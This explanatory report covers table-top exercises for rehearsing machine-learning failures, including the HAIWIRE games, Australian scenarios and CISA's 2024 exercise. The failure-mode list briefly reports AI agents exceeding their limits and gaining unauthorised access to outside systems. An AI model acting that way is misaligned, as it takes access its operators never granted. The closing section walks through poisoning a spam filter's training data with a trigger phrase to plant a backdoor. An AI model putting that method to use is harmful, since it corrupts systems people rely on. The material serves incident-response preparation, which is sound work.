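# Table-top exercises for anticipating how machine-learning systems fail in deployment

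## What a table-top exercise is and why AI systems need their own

A table-top exercise is a guided discussion in which the people who would handle an emergency work through an invented one and say what they would do at each step, without touching a live system. City governments, hospitals and company security teams use the method to prepare for emergencies such as chemical spills, power cuts and ransomware. Some organisations now use it to prepare for failures of machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules that a programmer wrote. These include systems that read X-rays, filter spam or sort insurance claims, as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

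Table-top exercises come from war games. Players of an early Prussian game discussed their decisions afterwards, and in 1824, as Schuurman recounts, the younger Reiswitz replaced the game board with a simple topographical map. RAND, a research institute that advised the US military, applied the idea to politics in the mid-1950s with its "Cold War Game". Two of its divisions built rival versions. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), one failed because its designers could not turn human behaviour into usable numbers for game theory, while the social scientists' version spread to universities and the State Department.

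Emergency planners later wrote the procedure down. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) first issued its exercise doctrine in 2002, according to the preface of *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2007). This report follows the 2020 edition. The standard guide for computer emergencies is Grance, Nolan and colleagues' *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (2006), written for NIST, the US standards institute. The *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a table-top exercise more briefly, as a "facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario" in an informal, stress-free setting, in which participants work from their existing plans and procedures.

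### One exercise from start to finish

A hypothetical insurer uses a model to sort incoming claims. The model approves some for immediate payment and sends the rest to a human assessor. The insurer has a written plan for computer incidents, and its managers want to know whether the plan would work if the model went wrong.

Planning begins with an objective. Grance and colleagues want every table-top exercise to check the plan's content, the roles it assigns and the dependencies it documents between teams. Under the DHS doctrine, an objective should also be specific, measurable and time-limited. In the manual's example, the staff of a fictional Central City must issue a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill. For the insurer, a usable objective might be to find out whether the claims team can name, within 15 minutes of a suspected fault, the person who may suspend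 automatic payments. "Improve our AI readiness" would not work as an objective, because a note-taker couldn't tell whether the session had met it.

Scope mostly means whose responsibilities the session covers and how long it lasts. Grance and colleagues allow two to eight hours for operational staff and two to four for senior managers. They advise running the two groups separately before bringing them together, since their responsibilities differ. Planning takes at least a month, and three for a large exercise. In *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, Hays and White (2024) say an outside firm usually charges $30,000 to $50,000, though they were arguing for a cheaper substitute, a language model that acts as the facilitator.

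The participants are the people with a job to do under the plan. For a security exercise, Hays and White list an incident commander, who leads the response, along with technical staff, a lawyer, a communications officer, someone from the helpdesk and a senior leader who can make high-stakes decisions. The insurer would also need whoever maintains the model and the assessors who would have to process claims by hand. If the insurer bought the model from a supplier, the supplier should take part too. A facilitator runs the discussion and a data collector takes notes.

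The scenario should be short. Grance and colleagues call it a common misconception that effective scenarios need a lot of detail; participants given a long one spend the session picking it apart. Two sentences would be enough here: "It is the second week after a severe storm. A regional manager mentions that payouts for roof damage look high."

From there the facilitator moves the story on with injects, pre-written messages that bring news or force a decision. In one of NIST's samples, the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is in a traffic jam and will arrive three hours late. Each inject has a sender, a recipient, a time and a channel. Grance and colleagues described injects as a tool for larger exercises in a simulated environment, and had table-top facilitators put questions to the room instead. Practice seems to have moved since. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and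 Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, reviewed 14 research papers; eight gave enough detail about the format, and in seven of those the exercise ran as a series of injects. The insurer's might go like this:

- 09:00, e-mail from the fraud team: of 40 approved roof claims, 11 have no photograph of any damage.
- 09:20, phone call from the model's supplier: it updated the model twelve days ago and cannot yet say whether that matters.
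- 09:45, message from a journalist, who asks whether a computer approved her neighbour's claim.
- 10:00, note from the facilitator: the head of claims, who alone may suspend automatic payments, is on a flight until the evening.

After each message, the participants say what they would do and the facilitator describes the result. Participants often get information only if they ask for it. In Hays and White's account, the facilitator tells anyone who proposes checking the firewall logs what they contain. If nobody asks, the facilitator withholds the information, and the group can discuss the omission afterwards. The DHS doctrine calls for a no-fault setting, which makes it easier for people to admit what they do not know.

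Designers differ over how much pressure to apply. CISA asks for a stress-free session, whereas Vykopal and colleagues write that exercises intentionally overwhelm trainees with information in order to imitate an emergency. The difference probably comes down to purpose: CISA's handbook is about finding weaknesses in plans, and the review is about training people. (Whether either aim succeeds is hard to say, since few of the exercises in the review collected data on it.)

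A debrief, which planners call a hotwash, follows immediately. The facilitator asks participants what they felt they did well, where they need training and which parts of the plan need changing. The exercise staff use the answers and the notes to write an after-action report. Under the DHS doctrine, they compare what people did with what they were expected to do under the plan, then look for the cause of each gap. A meeting turns the findings into corrections, each with an owner and a deadline, and someone tracks them until completion. For the insurer, one correction might require the head of claims to name, by 1 March, two deputies with authority to suspend automatic payments.

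### Red teaming, live drills and model tests

The insurer would learn from that session who can suspend payments and how the news would reach that person. Because the participants never used the model itself, the insurer needs other methods to find out how often the model makes mistakes.

| Method | What it exercises | What people do | Faults it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | The plan, and people's grasp of it | Describe their response to an invented failure | Unclear roles, missing authority, steps nobody thought of |
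| Live drill | People and their tools | Carry out the response, such as rolling back a model | Steps that look fine on paper but are slow or do not work |
| Red teaming | The model and the system around it | Attack or probe the real system | Inputs or conditions that make the system fail |
| Pre-release model test | The model | Measure its performance on set tasks | Errors that the testers expected and could measure |

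A red team might photograph one damaged roof from five angles and submit five claims. A model test would run several thousand old claims through the model and count the wrong approvals. In a live drill, staff would actually switch off automatic payments and work through the queue by hand, and they might discover that the switch needs a password only the supplier has. The table-top exercise would miss this fault if everyone in the room believed the switch worked.

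The official guides use some of these words more narrowly. Grance and colleagues use "test" only for measuring whether a system works, and "exercise" for people and plans. In the DHS doctrine, a "drill" covers a single function. Both guides also describe a middle form, the functional exercise, in which staff do their jobs in a simulated environment. Grance and colleagues advise holding a table-top exercise first, so that people know their roles before the more expensive event.

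Model tests and red teaming before release check a system against what *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls "anticipated failure modes under controlled settings", which is a limitation for systems already in use. The planner of a table-top exercise also has to anticipate the failure in order to write the scenario. But the decisions the exercise rehearses (who suspends the system, who tells customers, who does the work meanwhile) are much the same for many different faults, including some that nobody foresaw.

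### How machine-learning systems fail in use

A failure mode is a particular way in which a system can go wrong. Engineers have long listed such modes part by part and rated each one, in what they call failure mode and effects analysis, and whoever writes an exercise scenario needs some list of the same kind to choose from. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, compiled an early one at Microsoft and Harvard, and the poisoning and manipulation examples below come from it. The main modes for a system in use are these:

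- Changed input data. A model that learned from data gathered before the COVID-19 pandemic, to take the case in IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, from an association of privacy professionals, goes on making predictions for a world that no longer exists.
- Poisoned training data. Researchers slipped false records into the data behind a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin; at a poisoning rate of 8%, the dose changed by about 75% for half the patients.
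- Manipulated inputs. A little noise added to an X-ray image turns the model's reading from normal to abnormal.
- Biased outputs. A hiring model ranks women's applications below equally good ones from men.
- Users trusting wrong outputs. A nurse gives the dose on the screen although the paper chart contradicts it.
- Agents taking unintended actions. In recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), agents went past their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

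The warfarin and X-ray results come from experiments, but poisoning has also happened in public use. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, learned from its past conversations, and hostile users typed messages that corrupted its later ones.

Siva Kumar and colleagues sorted failures into eleven intentional ones, in which an adversary sets out to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones, in which the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". In their table, seven of the eleven attacks involve no break-in in the usual technical sense. This matters for response plans because the attacker sends the model a query, as any customer could, so a security team that watches for stolen passwords and strange logins won't notice the attack.

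The taxonomy's list of failures is now dated. Its six unintentional failures do not include biased outputs or users believing a wrong answer. The entries closest to today's agents concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In one example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room because its designers rewarded it only for moving the box.

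Failures are still divided into those with an attacker and those without, and this division explains much of why security plans fit AI badly. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, ordinary security reporting is based on the assumption that a malicious actor exploits a weakness, the system's operator suffers the harm, and a patch makes a repeat less likely. The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident, which the paper cites, requires only that an event involving an AI system results in harm, such as injury or a violation of human rights. There may be no attacker, and the people harmed may be outsiders. Some other definitions also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* found little consistency in how organisations define or classify these events, so an exercise is a good occasion for an organisation to decide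 what it will count as an incident. The insurer's storm scenario has no attacker, but participants with only a security plan could easily spend the first hour looking for one.

### Where an ordinary incident plan runs out

Response plans typically have six stages, which IAPP lists as preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. These stages still make sense for a faulty model. In a security blog post on AI incidents, Microsoft argues that several habits also carry over: someone is clearly in command, responders stop the harm before explaining it, and nobody gets into trouble for raising the alarm too early. The difficulties come from the assumptions behind the stages.

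AI failures can be harder to identify than conventional cyber incidents. Hays and White's sample exercise opens with every machine in the accounting department refusing logins and showing a demand for Bitcoin, so everyone knows that something has happened and roughly when. A model that loses accuracy as the world changes gives no such signal, and it may not have failed at any particular moment. IAPP suggests recording a baseline of normal performance so that drift can be detected. Microsoft writes that many organisations do not yet monitor AI systems for signs such as odd patterns in the outputs or a jump in user complaints, and may first hear of a problem from customers or social media. Even then, there may be little evidence, because privacy settings limit logging. If an exercise's first inject announces a confirmed AI failure, participants don't have to decide whether a few odd complaints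 count as an incident, which may be the hardest decision.

Then there is the variability of the outputs. With ordinary software, responders reproduce the fault, repair it and run the same input again to show that the repair worked. A language model may give a harmful answer to a prompt (the text a user types in) today and a harmless one tomorrow, so one clean run proves little. Microsoft's own teams work in stages. They block the known bad inputs within the first hour, widen the search and the blocks over the next 24 hours, and only later change the model or its filters. After each stage they keep watching. A plan with a single box for "resolved" has no room for a fix that probably works. (This problem belongs mainly to systems that generate text or images. The insurer's claims model may well give the same claim the same score every time.)

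Causes are harder to pin down too. A bad output can come from the training data, later adjustments to the model, what the user typed, documents the system looked up, or several of these together. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow the list without isolating one defect, and that a process that waits for certainty will stall. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, adds prompts, data sources, the tools an agent may use and the decisions it may take to what responders have to examine and preserve, and calls for coordination with vendors. In an exercise, a facilitator can ask, for example, who still has a copy of the model that was running when the failure occurred.

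The severity of AI failures is also hard to rate, because security teams classify incidents by whether someone read, altered or blocked access to data. A model that gives wrong medical advice fits none of those categories. Microsoft notes that staff will file a harm under "other" if the form has no category for it. Plans written for AI would help with this. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Incident-response frameworks and playbooks for AI ranked third for cost-effectiveness, though they were not in the top ten for importance.

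One of the questions IAPP says staff should be able to answer today is who can make the "no-go" decision to pause or stop an AI system's operations. Many apparently cannot. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident, while 32% thought it would take an hour or less. Asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know.

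The full results, in ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, also show that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding its AI systems. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% reported a documented process that their organisation tests regularly. These figures measure what respondents know, not what their organisations can do, and an auditor may never have heard of a switch that the engineers use every week. But that switch will be of little help to audit and security staff who don't know about it if a system fails while the head of claims is on a plane.

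The authority to stop a system is also of little use if nothing can replace the system, which is why *SoK* lists manual fallback among the things a response has to support. Suppose the insurer laid off most of its assessors after it bought the model. If it suspended automatic payments, there would be almost nobody to read thousands of storm claims. Whoever holds the authority would have to choose between paying some claims wrongly and paying hardly any.

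## Short role-plays for teams that deploy AI: In-Q-Tel and Australia's National AI Centre

An organisation can look for gaps like these without writing its own scenario, because In-Q-Tel and Australia's National AI Centre have both produced short, ready-made exercises about AI failures. *A Practitioner's Perspective* (Chadda, 2023) describes In-Q-Tel as an independent not-for-profit that connects government agencies with start-ups and venture capital. The National AI Centre is a government body that advises organisations on using AI. Most of the sessions are meant to take about an hour and none requires an engineer, which makes them easy to try but limits the problems participants can find.

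### 169 incidents, few of them attacks

In-Q-Tel began by analysing 169 incidents from 1988 to 2021 that the media had reported. It did this in 2021 with BNH.AI, a Washington law firm that specialises in the risks of AI. There was no attacker in 95% of the incidents (all but eight or nine), according to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026.

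The accidents listed in In-Q-Tel's 2021 white paper *When AI Fails* include discrimination, user error, data drift, decisions the system had no authority to make, and "opaqueness", where nobody can tell how the system reached its output. A planner who picked scenarios at random from the taxonomy by Siva Kumar and colleagues would mostly rehearse attacks instead.

The 95% figure probably overstates the share of accidents. A wrongful arrest makes the news, but a model's owner may not notice that someone has copied it by sending it thousands of queries, and would have reasons to keep quiet if they did. The sample also ends in 2021, before most organisations had chatbots or agents that a stranger could manipulate by typing instructions. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often attacks happen today, but it is a good reason to rehearse at least one failure that has no attacker.

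Brennen, who counts near misses as AI incidents, warns that finding an incident's cause can take weeks. Brennen therefore wants every system to have a "short-term containment plan" before deployment, setting out what to do with the system during those weeks. The insurer's plan might let the model go on approving claims under $500 while assessors read the rest. Brennen also lists nine topics for an organisation's AI incident policy, including how to reproduce and verify a reported fault, how to preserve the affected system and its data as evidence, and when to watch a faulty system instead of stepping in.

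Brennen's slides present the incident count and then the exercises, with no explanation of how one led to the other. The two are consistent, though, since the exercise In-Q-Tel has documented best is about an accidental fault.

### The deepfake detector

The slides advertise *When AI goes HAIWIRE* as a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In the example, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes, or videos faked with AI. An intelligence agency has used the tool to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is real.

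*Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) gives the only detailed account of a session with this scenario, under the name "Deepfake Incident Response". The first author is the same Andrea Brennen, whose name the journal misspelled. The session took place in September 2023 at the National Defense University, which teaches US military officers and officials heading for senior posts, and lasted more than 90 minutes.

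FakeFinder, the tool in the story, shares its name and main fault with a real detector. IQT Labs, In-Q-Tel's prototyping group, built the real one from open-source models that had done well in a public competition. Colleagues audited it between July and September 2021. IQT Labs' *AI Assurance* (2021) reports three main findings: the tool detected only videos in which one face had replaced another, its results might be biased, and it was a prototype not ready for everyday use.

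The bias finding came from measurement, which Brennen and Ashley, in *AI Assurance*, a companion post, describe step by step. The team labelled a small set of videos by hand according to the apparent race and sex of the people in them. BNH.AI then tested two of FakeFinder's six models. One test was the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = (share of faces in a protected group that the model marks as fake) ÷ (share in a comparison group)

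The comparison groups were White people for race and men for sex. The lawyers looked for a ratio above 0.8, a threshold they borrowed from US discrimination law. Both models fell below it for South Asian faces, though the team suspected that the sample had too few such faces.

The disparity in errors was bigger. In one of the models, the false-positive rate, meaning the share of real videos classified as fake, was 6.44 times as high for East Asian faces as for White faces.

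The tool's verdict looks the same whoever is in the video, but an analyst has less reason to trust it for some groups than for others. As an invented example, suppose half of the videos an agency checks are fake, and the tool catches 80% of the fakes whoever is in them. If it wrongly flags 2% of real videos of White speakers, the chance that a flagged video of a White speaker is fake is 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.02), or about 98%. If it wrongly flags about 13% of real videos of East Asian speakers, the chance for a flagged video of an East Asian speaker falls to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.13), or about 86%.

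### Playing the incident response team

Participants play the AI incident response team of a US intelligence agency. There are seven roles: a deputy director, a senior analyst, a data scientist, a foreign liaison officer, and one person each for legal and privacy matters, communications, and information security. The moderator first hands out an incident report in which a character who tested FakeFinder on his own videos alleges that it performs badly. The group discusses what to do, and then the injects begin.

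The team must decide what to do about the tool and what to tell its superiors about the video before anyone knows how bad the fault is. In the 2023 session, the scenario then added an imminent Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which left little time for human analysts to check the tool's result. The participants argued about the danger of not reporting the video and about how much confidence to express, and decided to go ahead with the intelligence. In the scenario, the intelligence was wrong, and the president's senior adviser rebuked them.

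Two participants wrote about their aims in the exercise. Colonel Lisa Pagano-Wallace, an Air Force intelligence officer of 20 years, played the senior analyst. She wanted to keep the team's stated confidence at medium or low. She also wanted everyone to see the mistake as a failure of the tool and not of her analysts, which put her in direct conflict with the data scientist. Commander Hermie Mendoza, the deputy director, thought that settling who was accountable at that point would only take effort away from the decision. She preferred to be open about the fault and concentrate on fixing it. A real response team could easily have the same argument while the faulty tool is still running.

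Pagano-Wallace concluded that intelligence staff need to understand how their tools are made, and that analysts should state the limits of their sources, whether or not these include AI. Pagano-Wallace also concluded that people who do not know each other respond slowly (the organisers had deliberately mixed students from different seminars). Mendoza worried more that people who use a machine repeatedly come to trust its results and may carry its errors into their own later judgements.

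The lessons are sensible, but there is little evidence for them. Both participants co-wrote the article with the exercise's designer, and nobody measured whether the students handled a later problem any better. Because the agency was invented, the session could not reveal gaps in a real plan. Perhaps the most interesting detail, which the article mentions only briefly, is that the group went ahead under pressure even though Pagano-Wallace arrived suspicious of facial recognition and argued for caution from the start. Training people to distrust a tool may not help much if they have no agreed way of acting on that distrust when time is short.

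In-Q-Tel had earlier run the exercise with groups from US intelligence agencies. It has published no results from those sessions.

### HAIWIRE as a card game

HAIWIRE is also a card game, with 20 incident cards and 40 inject cards. It needs no moderator with special knowledge, only a dealer. IQT Labs' *HAIWIRE Short Play Rules* set out a round as follows:

1. Someone draws an incident card and reads it aloud, and the group spends about two minutes agreeing on a response.
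2. The group draws two, three or four injects, depending on the colour of the incident card. Red cards, for injury or death, carry four.
3. The group discusses the first inject for another two minutes and changes its response if necessary.
4. Someone rolls a ten-sided die. On 1 to 7 the response fails and the inject stays in play. On 8 or 9 it partly succeeds and the group discards the inject. On 10 it succeeds completely and the incident is over.
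5. The group goes on to the next inject, and after the last one it reflects on its responses.

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about real failures. On one IQT Labs card, a navigation app sends drivers towards a wildfire. On another, a lender's algorithm offers men ten times as much credit as women. Some injects raise problems that investigators could well meet in practice. For example, the best engineers cannot find the cause and want more time and money, most log entries from around the time of the incident have vanished, or two suppliers point out that the company signed a non-disclosure agreement about the technology under review. Other injects are jokes, such as a two-week strike by data scientists who want better cold brew.

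Winning the game does not show that a team is ready, because the die roll does not depend on how good the group's response was. With four injects, the chance of rolling at least one 10 is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The rules also allow a six-sided die, on which only a 6 is a complete success, and this raises the chance to 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. Both figures leave out the four good-news cards, which end an incident without a roll. The randomness does have some value, because responders can do everything right and still fail, and a failed roll makes the players keep thinking.

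The die is optional in the longer version of the game. A group of five or more can also appoint a "Conscience of the Community". Before the next incident, this player judges how well the group dealt with the harm and prevented more of it, including any harm the injects caused. The player's judgement is closer to an assessment than a die roll is, though it is still one person's opinion.

None of the 20 incident cards describes an attack on a model. On one, a lawmaker uses the company's model to make deepfakes for an election campaign, and on another, a medical chatbot exposes patients' data for unstated reasons. The deck therefore resembles the mix in In-Q-Tel's 169 incidents. Attackers appear mostly in the injects, where they install ransomware or buy stolen source code, usually while the group is already dealing with something else.

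IQT Labs estimates from play tests that one incident takes 12 to 15 minutes, but it has published nothing about what players learned. A company could use the game to get people talking about AI failures for the first time. The rules do not require anyone to write anything down, so a company that wants a list of things to fix will have to add a note-taker.

### The Australian scenarios

The Australian exercises are much more closely tied to an organisation's own arrangements. The facilitator guide, the National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), dates from January 2026, and the Centre was still offering the same version in July. It covers three scenarios, whose concepts the Centre developed with help from AI:

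- *Sam, the helpful assistant*: a chatbot saves a business time but starts to mislead its customers.
- *The invisible shortlist*: an AI tool that screens job applicants raises suspicions of discrimination, and applicants cannot see how it works.
- *The winning application*: an organisation used generative AI to write a grant application, which turns out to contain false claims and citations.

Three to five people take part, including the facilitator, who can be anyone in the organisation. Participants can be staff, executives, board members or a mixture. According to the web page for the National AI Centre's *Test your scenario*, they need no technical knowledge, and a mix of roles works best.

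Two weeks ahead, the facilitator chooses a scenario and sends everyone the Centre's six "essential practices" for using AI responsibly. Participants do not see the scenario until the day. The hour is divided into 10 minutes for the introduction and briefing, 10 for a first discussion, 30 for the injects and 10 for agreeing on actions. Facilitators may adapt the discussion, but the Centre tells them not to change the core of the scenario and to use the injects as written. An insurer that wants to rehearse a failure of its claims model will therefore not find a scenario for it here. The closest match is probably the shortlist, because that tool also sorts people's applications and passes some over.

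### An hour with Sam

Suppose the insurer also bought a chatbot from a supplier to answer customers' questions about their cover on its website. Four managers meet to play the Sam scenario. Each has a printed briefing, and the facilitator shows the scenario on a screen and reads it aloud.

The discussion prompts cover accountability, harm to customers, human oversight and control over tools from outside suppliers. The scenario is also meant to cover disclosure. The National AI Centre's guide does not match these subjects to the six practices in the Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), but most are easy to match. The questions in the last column are invented for the insurer.

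| Subject | Closest essential practice | What the insurer might have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the chatbot's mistakes | Decide who is accountable | Is the head of claims or the website team responsible for what it tells people about storm damage? |
| Harm to customers | Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Can we find everyone who received the wrong answer? |
| Human oversight | Maintain human control | Who can switch it off on a Sunday? |
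| The supplier | Measure and manage risks | Does the supplier have to warn us before it changes the model? |
| Disclosure | Share essential information | Do customers know that they are not talking to a person? |

This scenario has no separate prompt for the remaining practice, "Test and monitor". It comes up only if someone asks how the insurer would have noticed the wrong answers. A facilitator could easily add that question, since the Centre allows changes to the discussion.

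The injects then put participants under more pressure. The Centre expects strong reactions when discussing complaints, legal risk or damage to the organisation's reputation, and expects some participants to focus on fixing the chatbot or blaming the supplier. The facilitator should bring them back to who is accountable, who needs to know and what happens to the customers.

The guide's most useful advice is to question vague answers. If someone says "We would check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. At the insurer, the team might learn within a minute that the only rule about the chatbot is in an e-mail from the person who bought it, who has since left. Follow-up questions work just as well on "we would tell the regulator" or "IT would turn it off".

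In the last ten minutes, the group fills in a reporting template. The Centre asks for up to three priority issues in how the organisation governs its AI, and between one and three actions that it could realistically make progress on in the next few months. The insurer's entries might be:

- Issue: nobody reads the chatbot's conversations unless a customer complains.
- Issue: the contract does not oblige the supplier to announce changes to the model.
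- Action: from 1 April, the customer service manager reads 50 conversations a week and reports wrong answers to the head of claims.

Afterwards, the facilitator sends round a short summary of decisions, risks and actions. The number of entries is probably kept small on purpose, since a team of four with other jobs is more likely to finish two actions than fifteen. But a fourth issue may be lost unless the facilitator also keeps the full notes. The guide does not ask anyone to rate how likely or how serious each issue is, so somebody will have to do that before the findings can go into a risk register.

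The other two scenarios run in the same way. The shortlist adds questions about how to involve applicants and workforce representatives. The grant application is unusual because the organisation got what it wanted, and the Centre warns that participants may play down the problem for that reason. No system broke down either. A text generator invented some references, which is normal for such systems, and nobody checked them. The scenario is a good test of whether an organisation would treat an error as an incident even when it still got the result it wanted.

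The Centre has published no results from the exercises. There is no public count of the organisations that have run a session, no sample of completed templates and no follow-up on whether teams carried out the actions they agreed on. The case for the exercises therefore rests only on their design, which seems reasonable.

### Without an engineer in the room

The three formats differ most in what they leave behind.

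| | Deepfake role-play | HAIWIRE cards | *Test your scenario* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Seven assigned roles | A small group; five or more for the optional Conscience | Three to five, including the facilitator |
| Technical knowledge | Helpful for the data scientist's role | None | None |
| Length | 60 minutes as advertised; over 90 in 2023 | 12 to 15 minutes per incident | 60 minutes |
| Written record | No set form | No set form | Up to three issues and one to three actions |
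| Published results | One session, with two participants' reflections | None | None |

The National AI Centre tells facilitators to avoid "technical deep dives" and to steer the conversation away from how the AI works. This is sensible because one enthusiast could use up the whole hour, and a small business that rents a chatbot may employ nobody who could explain how it works. For teams that build or customise AI systems, the implementation version of the Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* offers more detailed advice. But avoiding technical detail also prevents the exercise from exploring some failures.

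Managers may not know their options when an AI system goes wrong. Robert Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, describes several in an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). Responders might stop an agent halfway through a task, return to an earlier version of the model, or cut off the documents that the system consults while other systems still depend on them. A group of managers is likely to say "switch it off" and move on, without realising that this would also stop something else. Saul points out that the engineers and data scientists who know a model's history may never have taken part in an incident response, and urges companies to include them in table-top exercises.

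A group without an engineer can also agree on a plan based on a false belief. If everyone assumes that the supplier can restore last month's chatbot, the exercise will go smoothly and the assumption will not appear in the template. An easy partial remedy, which neither organisation suggests, is for the note-taker to write down every technical claim the group relies on, such as "we keep the logs for a year", and send the list to an engineer or the supplier the next day.

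No such list would have uncovered the fault in FakeFinder, because finding it required someone to label videos and count errors. The players at the National Defense University had a data scientist among their roles, but they learned of the fault from the scenario. Similarly, a team that plays *The invisible shortlist* can decide who should check its recruitment software for discrimination, but the exercise will not show whether the software discriminates.

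The other large gap in the Australian scenarios is the lack of deliberate attacks. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes that NIST divide AI incidents into attacks on an AI system and cases where the system's misuse or malfunction causes harm, with separate guidance for each. All three Australian scenarios belong to the second group, so an organisation could run them all without dealing with anyone who is trying to make its model fail.

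## A poisoned spam filter: the US cybersecurity agency's exercises of 2024

CISA's exercises cover the attacks that the Australian scenarios leave out. On 13 June 2024, the agency brought more than 50 specialists to Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, to work through an attack on a company's AI systems. CISA called it the federal government's first table-top exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that plans for cyberattacks with companies, led the four-hour exercise.

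The press release names 13 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, and five government bodies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). Four of the companies (Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence) sell security products for AI systems. Officials from other countries also attended, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Most participants therefore built AI, defended it or investigated attacks on it. CISA left companies that only use AI, such as power grid operators and banks, for a second exercise later in the year.

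CISA also went into the day wanting material for a playbook it was writing, a set of instructions for who does what in an incident. It planned to publish the playbook by the end of 2024.

### Four objectives and a definition

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives four main objectives, which applied to both exercises:

- Explore what companies and government could tell each other about cyber incidents involving AI.
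- Examine how companies respond to an AI incident that develops in several stages.
- Identify what needs improving in the response plans of industry and government, in their information sharing and in their resilience.
- Assess what the federal government, industry and foreign partners each need from the others, and what each can offer.

None of these would pass the DHS doctrine's test for an objective, because a note-taker could not tell whether 50 people had "explored" information sharing well enough. The vagueness is understandable, since there was no joint plan to check in June 2024 and the session was closer to research for writing one. But it also means nobody can tell whether the participants did better in the second exercise than in the first.

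For these exercises, CISA defined an AI incident as anything that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of any other system it enables or creates, or of the information stored on any of them. Confidentiality, integrity and availability correspond to the usual fears that someone will read data, alter it or block access to it.

The words "without lawful authority" in CISA's definition exclude failures in which everyone involved had permission to do what they did. One example is when the insurer's supplier updates the claims model and the model starts to approve bad claims. Others are biased outputs, changed input data and users who trust a wrong answer. Most of In-Q-Tel's 169 incidents had no attacker and would probably fall outside the definition too.

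Break-ins by AI agents are harder to classify. An agent that breaks into another company's server endangers the server's confidentiality without authorisation. But the server is neither the AI system nor something the AI system enabled or created, so lawyers could dispute whether the break-in qualifies.

CISA is a security agency with no responsibility for fair hiring, so it had good reason to limit its definition as it did. But a company that copied the definition into its own response plan would have trouble applying it, because it depends on the cause of the failure, which responders often learn last. When phishing e-mails start getting past a filter, the cause may be an attack or a badly trained filter. If the plan covers only attacks, responders won't know at first whether to use it.

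### The scenario

CISA did not make the scenario public at the time, which Axios described as standard practice, but later published it for others to use. In the scenario, a company has two separate problems, one in its e-mail filter and one in a chat model.

The scenario opens with an alert about phishing, e-mails that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Such alerts are routine for security teams, but this one tests whether the recipients know which of the company's defences depend on machine learning and who maintains them. At the insurer, the security team might forward the alert to all staff with a reminder to be careful, but not tell the two data scientists who maintain the filter.

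Players then learn about the filter, "Spam-A-Less", which the company has recently fine-tuned. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, here of wanted and unwanted e-mail. The weak point is how the company controls changes, including who approved the new version, where the examples came from and whether anyone kept the old filter. Many companies have strict rules for changing ordinary software but none for adding data to a model, so one of the engineers may simply have downloaded the examples.

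Next, phishing messages flood into people's inboxes. Every filter misses some, so the company must first decide whether this is more than normal variation, which requires a record of how many usually get through. It must then decide what to do before anyone knows the cause. If it switches the filter off, all the ordinary spam arrives as well. Going back to the earlier version is better, if someone kept it and has the authority to restore it. Holding all outside e-mail would stop the phishing but also block messages from customers. This inject exposes plans that have a step called "contain the incident" but do not list the options or the drawbacks of each.

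### Looking for the cause

The search for the cause tests whether security staff and data scientists, who rarely work together, can combine what they know. The security staff will look for an intruder and find none, because the attacker never entered the company's network. The data scientists will test the filter on ordinary e-mail and find that it works well.

Both groups are right. The company had fine-tuned the filter on an open-source dataset that an attacker had poisoned. The filter learned from the poisoned examples to let through messages containing a particular phrase, called a trigger. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

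A simplified filter shows why the tests miss it. Suppose the filter counts how often each phrase appears in spam and in legitimate mail, as many older filters do, and that it has learned from 50,000 messages of each kind. The attacker adds 500 messages that contain an odd phrase, such as "quarterly parking review", and labels them all legitimate. No spam in the dataset contains the phrase. The filter adds one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, and then updates its estimate roughly like this:

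new odds of spam = old odds × (0 + 1) ÷ (500 + 1)

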